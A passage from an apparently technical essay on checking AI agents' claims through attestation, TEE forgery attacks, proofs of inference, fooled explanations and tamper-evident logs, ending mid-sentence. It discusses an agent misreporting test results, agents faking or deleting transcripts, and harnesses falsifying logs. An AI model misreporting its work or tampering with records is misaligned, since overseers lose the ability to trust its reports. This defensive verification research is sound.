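Platform attestation describes a machine, but a customer in a dispute usually needs evidence about one reply. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes that the software inside the TEE issue a signed record for each request. The current draft covers Intel TDX and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It describes the receipt as "Attester-signed Evidence, not an appraisal verdict", because a verifier must still appraise the hardware attestation that the receipt refers to.

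| What the receipt binds together | Limits |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | The operator chooses these labels |
| Hash of the model files | Does not by itself prove that the machine loaded or ran them |
| Hashes of the request and response | Fix the exact bytes, but do not prove that the model produced this response from this request |
| Hash of the hardware attestation document, and the machine's measurements | Somebody must verify the document separately |
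| Time of completion, unique receipt number and optional nonce | The nonce protects against replay only if the party checking the receipt supplied it |
| Sequence number | Informational only, and restarts with the software |
| Issuer and policy version | The operator names the issuer; the policy version is informational |
| Running time, peak memory and security mode | The software that issues the receipt supplies these values |

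If the hardware evidence also passes, the receipt shows that a key tied to attested software signed these values. The machine typically obtains its attestation at startup, so the receipt does not show that this inference ran at the time of the attestation. The receipt also covers only the main processor. Tsyrulnikov forbids presenting it as evidence that the GPU was in confidential mode, so a customer who cares about step 2 above needs separate evidence for that step.

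The sequence number provides a limited check on completeness. If the provider discards receipt 7, the customer can see the gap between 6 and 8, although the draft does not count a gap as a verification failure. But compromised software can assign any numbers to its receipts, so it could omit a failed run without leaving a gap, as it could with numbered log entries.

For the coding agent, a receipt could tie the words "all 212 tests passed" to the customer's request and to a named model file. The receipt would not show whether the tests passed, and the draft lists model correctness among the things AIR does not prove.

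### Forged evidence and false reports

An attacker who can forge attestation evidence can make a customer believe that approved software on a protected machine wrote a report when another program did. The report could still be true, since an unapproved model can run tests and count them correctly. Sound attestation correctly identifies the report's origin, but the report can still be false.

Chip makers can respond to forged attestations by releasing new firmware or hardware, or by revoking keys. These measures would not correct a wrong count from approved software. Correcting that requires an independent record of the test run.

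TEE.fail, an attack that researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published in October 2025, made it cheap to forge attestations. The researchers placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* puts the cost of the device at under $1,000. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the method builds a dictionary that translates encrypted values back into the original data. The researchers recovered cryptographic keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP systems. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying that the keys included, in some cases, attestation keys "from fully updated machines in trusted status", so insisting on the latest updates would not have protected a customer.

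Whoever holds such a key can sign evidence for a machine that has no protection. NVIDIA's GPU attestation was also affected because it relies on the confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor. The researchers showed that an attacker could run AI workloads outside any TEE and still pass NVIDIA's attestation. With a stolen key, a dishonest provider could replace the coding agent's model with a cheaper one, or use a harness that alters the count, and still pass the customer's checks. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's system, describes the GPU's own protections as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, so outsiders also have trouble checking them for weaknesses.

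Intel replied to TEE.fail that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat these enclaves are supposed to cover.

Excluding physical attacks matters little to a company worried about hackers who break in over the internet, but it matters a great deal to a customer who doubts the provider's own account of what its agent did, because the provider, or the cloud company it rents from, has the server in its building. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* places another attack outside the threat model because it requires physical access, but still offers fixes, the first of them from December 2025.

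In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described a cheaper interposer, built from $159 in parts, that makes selected writes to memory disappear, so that the processor goes on using old data. The processor does not detect the loss, because old data still decrypts correctly and these chips do not check that memory holds the latest version. On Intel TDX, the researchers gave a virtual machine under their control the launch measurement of a legitimate one. The TDX module then issued a valid report for it, so a machine with a backdoor could pass as the trusted one. Earlier interposer attacks on up-to-date TDX systems could only read data, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

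DDRop works without stealing an attestation key, so Intel has no leaked key to find and revoke. The attacker needs one brief visit to the server and can do the rest in software. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that a data-center insider could make the visit, or that someone could fit the device while the server is in transit. They also mention access under legal compulsion.

### Forgery without touching the server

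Some attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that the researchers say works every time. It lets a malicious cloud host access protected memory and forge attestation reports.

Mior, made public in November 2026, has similar effects but exploits a separate flaw, so the fix for Fabricked does not address it. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own summary, describes a software-only attack that can forge valid reports. The ETH Zurich team copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one. The malicious machine's signed reports then described the harmless software, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

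The attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. A cloud operator normally controls both. The researchers point out that AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP explicitly distrusts the BIOS, so AMD cannot easily call this attack out of scope. They ran it on only one processor, from the recent Zen 5 generation, but consider the two previous generations potentially affected.

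AMD dates its firmware fix for Mior to 12 August 2026, but planned to give server makers the matching platform firmware only in December. Customers then have to get a BIOS update from the server maker. Until it arrives, an operator could use the attack to produce evidence that a remote customer would accept.

Skyfall, which researchers at ETH Zurich and Google disclosed in the same week, reads secrets without forging reports. The team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine. The same kind of access could expose the private key that software inside a virtual machine needs to sign receipts. A host with that key could sign receipts for replies that the protected software never produced.

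### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

An attacker can also leave the evidence intact and redirect the customer's connection. Many services deliver attestation evidence while the customer's computer sets up a connection with TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The customer's software must verify that it is connected to the machine the evidence describes.

In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) analyzed seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection. Using ProVerif, a program that searches mathematical models of protocols for attacks, they found that all seven allow relay attacks. In a relay attack, a genuine machine supplies evidence with correct signatures and measurements, and the customer's software approves it, but the customer's data goes to a different machine, which also sends the reply.

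The public catalog of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2026-33697. The entry, *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks*, concerns Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system for AI, on both AMD and Intel hardware. Cocos AI tied its attestation evidence to a temporary key for the connection but not to the connection itself, so an attacker who extracted the key could divert the session. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that other affected systems include Contrast, from Edgeless Systems, and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

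The catalog entry rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for severity. Sardar (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail*, compares this with scores of 2.5 to 5.9 for several hardware attacks and stresses that a relay needs no physical access. Sardar's list also shows no catalog entry for TEE.fail. This is probably because the vendors treat physical attacks as out of scope, not because the attack is minor, since it recovers attestation keys.

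Sardar and colleagues first told a vendor about the problem in October 2025, and the catalog entry appeared in March 2026. In July, a proposed internet standard with the same weakness was withdrawn. Sardar and colleagues fault its successor for tying the evidence to the connection without using a secret that both ends share. They say sending evidence after the connection is in place may prevent relays. By the end of August, they were disclosing eleven more potential vulnerabilities in this family of designs, the worst with a preliminary score of 9.8.

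Later discoveries also affect receipts that customers already hold. If an Intel TDX server signed a receipt for the coding agent's report in March 2026, the signature still verifies today, but DDRop has since shown how someone with access to the server could have given a different program the same measurement. A timestamp from an outside service could prove that the receipt existed before September, when the researchers published the attack, but not that nobody had found the weakness earlier.

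## Proofs that a computation or an explanation was carried out correctly

A customer who doubts the server's hardware can ask for a proof of computation instead. The provider first publishes a commitment that fixes its model's weights, θ. With each reply y, it then supplies a mathematical proof that

`y = f_θ(x, r)`

Here x is the whole text the model received, r is the randomness used to choose among likely words, and f is the program that runs the model. Unlike an Attested Inference Receipt, a proof of inference proves that the named model produced this response from this request. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes such a system for openly published models. Anyone can check its proofs at any later time without having the weights. The guarantee depends only on cryptographic assumptions, so an attack like DDRop would not weaken old proofs.

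### Commitment, soundness and zero knowledge

Sable's commitment is the root of a Merkle tree built from the weights. Anyone with a copy of an open model can recompute the root, and a provider that swaps in other weights can't prove its replies against the same root.

A proof system is sound if a provider making a false claim has almost no chance of producing a proof that passes. The verifier could get the same assurance by redoing the whole computation, but the point is to do far less work. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, build on a classic shortcut, Freivalds' algorithm, which lets a trusted processor check an untrusted GPU. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers. Suppose the GPU has to multiply these two and gets one entry wrong:

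`A = [1 2; 3 4]   B = [5 6; 7 8]`
`correct product: [19 22; 43 50]`
`GPU's answer C:  [19 22; 43 51]`

The checker picks two random numbers, v = (v₁, v₂), and compares A(Bv) with Cv. For large matrices, this takes far less work than multiplying A by B. Here the results differ by v₂, so the check misses the error only if v₂ is zero. If the checker draws v₂ from two billion values, the chance of missing the error is one in two billion.

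Systems like Sable apply the same principle to the whole computation. They express every step as equations, then use random challenges to reduce billions of equations to a few that the verifier can test. The prover gets each challenge by hashing its own earlier messages, so the two sides never have to be online together. Solberg's analysis puts a cheater's chance of passing any one challenge at about 2⁻¹⁰³.

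The equations hold only modulo a prime p close to 2³¹. If a quantity could exceed p, a prover could cheat by adding p to it, and every equation would still hold even though the computation was wrong. Solberg therefore bounds every quantity in the model and proves that none can wrap around.

Zero knowledge is a separate property, which a proof has if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. A company with secret weights needs this. Sable does not provide it, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so Sable suits open models. Even a proof's size can leak information about the model, so *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a model piece by piece, keeps the proof of each piece at 3.2 to 3.7 KB regardless of the model's width.

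### Rounding and random choices

Computers usually run language models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each step, so the order of the steps can affect the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each addition rounds back down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and then every later word may change as well.

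Solberg avoids the problem by replacing the model with a version that uses only integers, so the inputs determine how every value is rounded. The provider has to serve this version to its customers, because the proof does not apply to the original. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights, the two versions give the same most likely next word at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. The integer version scores 1.4 percentage points lower on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

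The conversion can also change how a model writes out its reasoning. Solberg gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to the original and integer versions of the related model Qwen3-32B. The original opened its answer in a step-by-step style 92 times, and the integer version did so 527 times. Anyone who has measured how reliable the original's explanations are would have to repeat the measurement on the integer version.

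*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) leaves the floating-point model unchanged. The provider proves a random sample of the computation, and the verifier accepts results within the error that rounding could cause. This catches a provider that secretly runs a cheaper model, but it allows smaller deviations. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the words of every reply and still pass, while changing "209" to "212" takes only about one word. Song lists this kind of small tampering as something the system does not protect against.

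If the provider could choose r, the random value used in sampling, it could rerun the coding agent until it reported "all 212 tests passed", then produce a valid proof of that run. Sable derives r from a nonce that the client supplies, and its proof covers every word of the reply and the rule for stopping.

By contrast, Solberg reports that FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, does not check sampling. Its default proof covers a single word, the most likely next one. A reply that someone has cut short still verifies, so "All 212 tests passed" would pass without the clause about the deleted tests. AEX's final signature would reveal the cut.

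### What proofs cost in 2026

Until recently, proofs of this kind were too slow for ordinary use. *DiFR* (2025) cites a time of 803 seconds for zkLLM, a system from 2024, to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights. It also cites an extrapolation to 18 days for a reply of 2,000 tokens (words or word fragments), which assumes a separate proof for every token. But once a reply exists, a model can process all of it in one pass, and a single proof can cover that pass.

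Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a protocol for provable inference, in November. The paper gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money. A user cannot reliably detect the substitution from the replies. FlashProve keeps the weights hidden and works on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Its developers proved the protocol's soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but they tested the software that implements it rather than proving it correct.

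The table's zkLLM figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and its figure for DeepProve, another recent system, comes from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026). The figures for Sable and FlashProve come from Solberg, and those for FlashProve-Next come from Song.

| System | Model | Work proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One inference | 388 s |
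| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small | 16 tokens, on a CPU | 104 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | About 9 s on average |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 153 spot checks | 450 s |

The proofs differ too much in hardware and scope to be ranked. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model for Sable. For FlashProve, it takes 70 to 95 times as long, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. At public GPU prices, Solberg's proof for 4,096 tokens costs only 6.4 cents. But the proof is 135 MiB and takes a single processor core 19 seconds to check, so attaching one to every reply would be impractical. A provider that has served the integer version and kept x and r could instead prove only the replies that customers dispute.

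Some checks need less computation but give a weaker guarantee. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) stores a fingerprint of the model's intermediate values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Someone who has the model can recompute the values and see whether they roughly match. An auditor of an open model can therefore run the check, but a customer of a closed model cannot.

### The 212-tests report

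If the provider proves the computation behind the coding agent's report on the 212 tests, the customer knows that the committed model, given x and r, produced exactly those words. This means no engineer edited them and no router substituted a cheaper model.

The text x includes the test output, and a false test output does not invalidate the proof or an attestation. If x contains "209 passed, 3 failed", a customer who can read x has excellent evidence that the model misreported its input. But customers often cannot read all of x. Song's system binds the provider to its instructions while keeping them hidden, so an instruction to report success would not affect verification, as with AEX.

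*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system can also certify where an input came from. In its example, the system can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York. Such a certificate could show that the agent's "212 passed" came from a named test server. The customer would still have to decide whether to trust that server, and Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool outputs from the guarantee.

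The report's last clause, "because it was the simplest", is harder to verify. It is a claim about which part of the input tipped the model's choice toward patch B. A full proof covers every multiplication that led to those words, but it treats all those billions of steps alike and does not identify that part of the input.

### Certified test scores

A provider may want to certify a fact about the model, such as its score on a known test, rather than a fact about one reply. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) do this with trusted hardware in *PAL\*M*, and they call the approach property attestation. Their prototype combines an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Someone requests an operation and sends a fresh challenge. The protected software hashes the inputs, runs the operation and hashes the outputs. The processor then signs the results along with the GPU's attestation.

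The supported operations include dataset preparation, training, fine-tuning, evaluation and chat sessions. For an evaluation, the signed evidence would link the score to the model and the test set without revealing a confidential model.

Training datasets can exceed 800 GB, and the software reads records from ordinary storage in random order, so an attacker who controls the storage could swap a record between reads. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as it loads it, and combines the hashes in a way that gives the same total in any order. The overhead stayed below 11% for common operations. Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked a model of their protocol with Tamarin, a program for analyzing security protocols. But they exclude physical attacks, so an evaluator with access to the server might forge a score with an attack like DDRop.

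A provider could avoid that dependence with proofs of inference. At Solberg's price, proving the answers to 1,000 test questions of 4,096 tokens each would cost about $64, and anyone with the answer key could then mark the answers.

Either method certifies only that this model got this score on this test. The developer may have run the evaluation ten times with different instructions and published the best result. The test questions may have been in the training data, or the answer key may contain mistakes. The score is also an estimate from a sample of questions. If a model gets 90 out of 100 right, the margin of error is about six points either way, even when the questions fairly represent the model's work.

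The same limits would apply to a certified record of how often a model explains its decisions correctly. Certification would stop a provider from inventing the figure, but readers would still have to judge whether the decisions arranged for the test resemble a choice between two software patches.

### ExpProof and explanations that mislead

Banks and other lenders often have to explain a decision while keeping their model secret. Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, let them prove that they computed the explanation correctly. The explanation comes from LIME, a widely used method that approximates a complicated model near one case with a simple formula. For an applicant x, LIME works as follows:

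1. It makes many random variations z₁, z₂, … of the applicant's details.
2. It runs the model on each variation to get outputs y₁, y₂, …
3. It finds the weights w that best predict those outputs, giving more importance πᵢ to variations close to x:

`minimize  Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − w·zᵢ)²  +  α Σⱼ |wⱼ|`

The second term pushes most of the weights to zero, so only a few features remain. If income has the largest weight, the lender reports income as the main factor.

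Without a proof, a lender could run LIME on a different, fairer model, or redraw the variations until the explanation looked harmless. In ExpProof, the lender publicly commits to the model's weights and the source of randomness before any applicant arrives. The proof shows that the committed model both made the decision and labeled the variations, and that the variations came from the committed randomness.

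The lender also has to show that w is close to the best solution. It does this by supplying a solution to a related "dual" problem, rather than proving each step of the search. The dual solution's value can never exceed the minimum of the original problem, so if the value at w is at most ε higher than the dual value, w is within ε of the minimum, however the lender found it.

A correctly computed LIME explanation can still be wrong about the model. For example, a lender's model might approve people if their age and income are both above average or both below. For an applicant at the average of both, the model approves about half of the variations with a higher income and about half of those with a higher age. The fitted weights for age and income are therefore near zero, although these two factors fully determine the decision. A straight-line formula cannot describe a rule that depends on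 the combination of the two.

A dishonest lender can go further and build a model designed to fool LIME. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes such a model. LIME's random variations often look unlike any real person, so the model first predicts whether its input is a real case or an artificial variation. On a criminal-risk dataset, it used race to decide the cases of real defendants and an irrelevant feature to decide the variations. LIME reported the irrelevant feature as the explanation.

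ExpProof would not expose this trick, because the lender can commit to the combined model. The model's architecture is public, so readers might notice an explicit switch between two sub-models, but a neural network could learn the same behavior in its hidden weights. The proof would then correctly show that one model made the decision and labeled the variations, but the explanation would still hide the use of race.

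A lender can also try several explanations and pick a favorable one. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji and colleagues, 2019) searches for simple rules that closely imitate an unfair model but look fairer than the model is. ExpProof makes this harder by publicly fixing the explanation method and its settings, provided that someone other than the lender helps choose them.

### Evidence of an internal state, carried in the text

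Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, tries to certify something closer to a reason: which internal state a model passed through on the way to its answer. The experiments use small networks trained on an arithmetic task with four input numbers a, b, c and d, each from 0 to 15:

`z₂ = (a + b + c) mod 16`
`z₃ = (5z₂ + d) mod 16`
`y = z₃ mod 8`

The networks can reach the answer only through z₂ and then z₃. Adding 8 to z₂ also adds 8 to z₃, but the last step cancels the change. With inputs 1, 1, 2 and 1, the network normally computes z₂ = 4, z₃ = 5 and y = 5. If the experimenter replaces z₂ with 12, z₃ becomes 13 but the answer is still 5. Someone who sees only the question and the answer can't distinguish the two runs.

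Belay's software records z₂ as the network uses it and attaches an authentication code made with a secret key. Once a verifier has accepted the record, z₂ influences the wording of a short report. Each sentence has six places where the generator picks one of eight interchangeable words, such as "Here" or "Now". Each value of z₂ makes a different half of the words slightly more likely. Every report contains 24 of these choices, and a detector combines eight reports to find which of z₂'s 16 possible values fits best.

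Belay tested one simple network and one transformer, the design behind current language models, on 128 pairs of runs in public and another 128 that it had set aside before training. The detector identified the right state in every pair. When Belay altered, replayed or reordered the records, the verifier responded as intended.

The perfect scores show that the recording and the word patterns work under these conditions. They are weak evidence about ordinary language models, because Belay trained these networks to produce z₂ and built them so that the answer had to depend on it. In a separate experiment without that training, three transformers learned to give the right answer every time. Belay looked for z₂ inside one of them with linear probes, which are simple formulas for estimating a value from a network's internal numbers. At the best of 20 locations, a probe recovered z₂ only 23.8% of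 the time. Guessing would give about 6%, so the probe found some trace of z₂, but far too little to certify. The network may have stored the value in a form that such probes miss, or may never have computed it.

The scheme also depends on trusted equipment. A separate generator, not the network, chooses the telltale words after the software has recorded the state. Anyone who controls the software or holds the key could record z₂ = 12 for a run that used 4, and the generator would choose words to match the false record. Belay acknowledges that a separate authenticated record would be simpler and stronger wherever someone can store one. The pattern in the text is useful mainly when the text is shared without such a record, and nobody has yet tested whether the pattern survives paraphrasing.

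### Writing a reason as a predicate

Each of these systems certifies a predicate, a statement precise enough for a program to check. The predicate may be that the model computed this reply, that it scored 90 on this test, that these weights solve LIME's equation to within ε, or that z₂ was 4. Cryptographers can prove nearly any such statement about a computation, so progress on verifying a model's reports about its reasons depends on finding the right statements to prove.

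Some claims about reasons already have a suitable form. To test whether the stray comment led the agent to choose patch B, the predicate compares two runs with the same randomness:

`f_θ(x, r) chooses B, and f_θ(x without the comment, r) chooses A`

Two Sable proofs would establish this for about 13 cents if the texts are around 4,096 tokens. The result from one pair of runs might be due to chance, but the provider could repeat the pair with 100 values of r and prove the count. A large difference would be strong evidence that the agent's explanation left out something important.

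Proving that the explanation is right is much harder. The reason "because it was the simplest" can't be tested with a single edit like deleting the comment. A tester could make patch B longer, rename its variables or add a dependency, and the agent might respond to one of these changes and not the others. Someone has to decide which changes count as making the patch less simple, and the proof will apply only to that definition of simplicity.

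The predicate could instead refer to the model's internal values, since a proof of inference covers all of them. For example, a provider could prove that a particular measurement inside the network exceeded a threshold just before the agent chose B. Researchers would first have to show that the measurement tracks the model's judgment of simplicity and that changing the measured value changes the choice. Belay's probes did not find their target in a network with about half a million weights, even though the target was known exactly.

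## Checking agents' logs and claims of work against independent records

A proof of inference can establish that the model received the text "212 passed" and reported it, but not that anyone ran the tests. To find out what an agent did, investigators usually start with its log. Signatures and hash chains have done well in tests at protecting logs against later edits, but they don't help if the logging software writes false entries in the first place.

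### Sealing a true log and sealing a false one

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tampered with a finished log. The log holds people's decisions about whether a halted agent may resume. Each entry carries an authentication code, which the software computes with a secret key K from the entry, its number and the previous code:

`code_i = HMAC(K, i || entry_i || code_(i-1))`

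HMAC is a standard hash that needs a key. In 500 trials on ten-entry logs, Fernandez changed a field, deleted a middle entry, swapped two entries, replaced a code with random characters, or forged the first code and copied it into the second entry. Verification detected every change. This mostly confirms that the software works as designed, since computing a code that fits requires the key, and anyone who has the key could rewrite the whole log.

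Cutting entries off the end of a log leaves a shorter chain whose codes all still fit, and none of the 500 trials tested this. To detect the cut, someone else must hold one of the removed entries or its hash. The system in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) publishes a 32-byte hash on a public blockchain after every batch of events, at a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. In tests, it detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to show different histories to different people, with no false alarms. But it explicitly does not aim to ensure that the log is complete. Like Schneier and Kelsey's log, it protects only the entries made before an attacker takes over the machine.

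In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, an open-source coding harness, and then made aider falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model never wrote, stating that the agent had rerun the whole test suite and every test had passed. The chain verified on all 28 logs because aider had hashed exactly what it wrote.

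### Who writes the log

In most agent systems, only the harness writes the log. Dai and colleagues audited 16 agent frameworks with public source code, including OpenHands, Codex and Gemini CLI, and found that none keeps a log that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log, but the framework itself writes it. The other 13 keep nothing comparable. A language model scored the frameworks and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave partial credit on the last. Human reviewers checked only that disputed verdict and sided with the first model. The audit left out closed products such as Claude Code.

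Logs can also lose content when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model, 37 of 412 tool calls (9%) were missing from the saved logs, affecting 19 of 28 runs. Most of the missing calls had been sent simultaneously, and 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent rejects.

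The refused calls never ran, so these logs may still correctly record what the agent changed. But an investigator checking whether the agent had tried something forbidden could miss the attempt, because every such log looks complete. Dai and colleagues judged that 33 of the 365 unaltered logs from the study's five harnesses would mislead a reader. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

Agents may interfere with the evidence themselves. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from internal cybersecurity tests and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, investigated and documented attempts by agents to fake, edit or delete transcripts, and a few successful demonstrations of faked tool calls. An honest operator can therefore end up with an unreliable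 log if it keeps the log where the agents can reach it.

### What readers can tell from a log

A careful reader might be able to spot a false log without any outside record. Dai and colleagues tested this by running five coding harnesses on 14 tasks. Eight tasks reproduce failures from production incidents, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of bugs in open-source software. Each harness attempted each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for 140 runs. Three models then read the logs, the failing test's output from before the run, and the final code changes. They had to name the fault and quote the passages that supported their answer.

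In a separate test, the researchers copied 115 of the logs and made one change to each copy. They removed an entry, rewrote one (for example, turning a failed test into a pass) or added an event that never happened. They refined their method until Claude, shown both versions side by side, could no longer reliably pick out the altered one. Each reader then saw one version and judged whether anyone had altered it. Human volunteers did some of the same tasks.

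| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named the fault from the final code alone | 17% | 14% | 3% | not tested |
| Named the fault with the log | 91% | 74% | 81% | 11 of 14 tasks |
| Citations with support beyond the agent's own words | 69% | 41% | 48% | not tested |
| The reader's own estimate of that share | 87% | 96% | 94% | not tested |
| Altered logs called altered | 49% | 85% | 49% | 37% |
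| Clean logs called altered | 5% | 42% | 20% | 10% |

The logs were very useful for working out what had gone wrong, but much less useful for determining whether they had been altered. Gemini caught most of the altered logs, but also flagged two in five clean ones. Claude flagged few clean logs but missed half of the altered ones. If one log in ten were altered, about half of the logs Claude flagged would be clean.

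The models reading the logs also overestimated how much of their evidence was corroborated. The researchers used a fixed rule to trace each quoted passage to its author, and counted the passage as corroborated unless it was the agent's own narration. In one log, a tool's output confirming that a test file is unchanged counts, but the agent's next message, "All checks pass", does not. The rule is lenient, because the harness also records the tool output. Even so, the models' estimates were 18 to 55 percentage points too high. The researchers predicted that Claude would overestimate by at least 10 points on a new set of runs with GPT-5.5, and it overestimated by 30. Five people who checked the authorship of 100 citations agreed with the rule on 82, and most of their disagreements would have lowered the corroborated share further.

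Omissions were especially hard to notice. The researchers asked two of the models whether aider's logs were faithful. Claude doubted 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful logs. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 11 of 14 faithful logs. Claude doubted all 14 logs with the invented paragraph about passing tests, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it repeated that paragraph every time as the agent's own report.

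### A ledger outside the harness

A harness has to contact the model and act on the computer, whatever it writes in its log. Dai and colleagues record both activities separately from that log. A proxy relays traffic between the harness and the model and copies every request and reply. Another program records each process that starts and each file that changes. In later tests, this program also recorded each process's exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. A test runner returns zero if the tests passed. The harness cannot write to the ledger that holds these records.

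A script compares the log with the ledger in both directions. For example, if the ledger contains the model's message "209 passed, 3 failed, so I will try again" but the log does not, the harness left it out. If the log contains "all 212 tests passed" but the ledger does not, the harness invented or rewrote that message. The script needs a short set of rules for each log format, with exemptions for text that the harness is allowed to add.

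| Test | Alterations found | Clean logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harness that wrote falsely as it ran | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Claude runs, each altered log compared with its original | 98 of 115 | not measurable |
| DeepSeek runs, one log at a time | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exemptions named beforehand |
| GPT-5.5 runs, with the rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses under the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

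The single false alarm on the DeepSeek runs makes the method look better than it was at that stage, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading those logs. Most of the 37 false alarms had the same harmless cause, which was that a run's last tool output never goes back to the model, so the proxy does not see it. The GPT-5.5 runs are a fairer test because the researchers committed to every rule before the logs existed. There were no false alarms in 84 logs, but the true rate could still be three or four percent. The rules were strict enough to flag all 199 clean logs when the script compared each one with the ledger of a different task.

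Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and asked it to add one false entry to each of 100 logs without the rules catching it. All 65 attempts that used newly written text failed. All 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log succeeded, because the rules checked only whether the model had ever written that sentence. In practice, a harness could copy a true "all tests passed" from early in a run to a point where the tests were failing. A one-line fix stopped all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from one harness.

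A harness can also give the model false information. In 14 runs, the researchers changed the harness so that it would replace a failing test's output with a passing one before either the model or the log received it. The ledger recorded the false output too, because it was part of the traffic to the model. The exit code revealed the substitution in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, and it raised no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs. In two of the runs, the fault was still there at the end. Claude judged both correctly from the log alone, but with the ledger added it wrongly reported that the agent had fixed the fault. Two runs are weak evidence, but they illustrate a danger of trusting all of an outside record equally when the harness supplied part of it.

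The operator could still rewrite the ledger. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 exchanges, and each matched the ledger exactly. For two harnesses tested later, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the exchanges. These copies also cover only traffic with the model, so a dishonest operator could still change the record of processes and files. If the provider is also the operator, as it is for many commercial agents, its copies are not independent.

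The experiment covered only 14 tasks of at most seven minutes each, all under one operator. The ledger keeps an exit code for the last tool output but not the text, so the comparison would not detect a harness changing "212 passed" to "250 passed" in that output.

### Why one exception is enough to refute a claim

Even a good ledger can miss an action that bypasses the proxy. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers closed off the network so that the proxy was the only way out. Without a measure like that, an action's absence from the ledger is weak evidence that the agent didn't take it.

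Zhao works out how to check claims about many actions at once, such as "a person approves every external email". To be checkable, such a claim must first specify the policy, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and a rule for deciding. In Zhao's invented example, the narrower claim is that during March, every external email to which the agent added an attachment complied with policy P-7. P-7 requires that, before the email is sent, a signed-in person approve a grant, which is a permission specifying the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent writes one log, the firm's authorization server records grants, and the firm's mail gateway records deliveries.

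The verdict can be "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Zhao then proves a short lemma:

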